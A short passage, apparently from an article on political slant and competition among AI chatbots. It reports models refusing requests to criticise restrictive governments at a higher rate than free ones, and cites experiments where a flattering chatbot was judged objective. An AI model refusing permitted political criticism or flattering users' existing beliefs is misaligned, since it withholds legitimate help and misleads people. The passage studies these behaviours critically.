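A test by Meta's Oversight Board, which Osmonbekov also describes, gives some support to both sides. Ten commercial models refused an average of 34% of requests to criticise the governments of restrictive countries, compared with 14% for those of freer countries. But Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none, so someone refused by another model could have switched to one of them.

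Competition offers more protection against a private owner than against a government that controls which models people can use. It only works if users notice a model's slant and want to avoid it. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, some participants called a flattering chatbot objective, so competition for users could reward models that tell people what they already believe.
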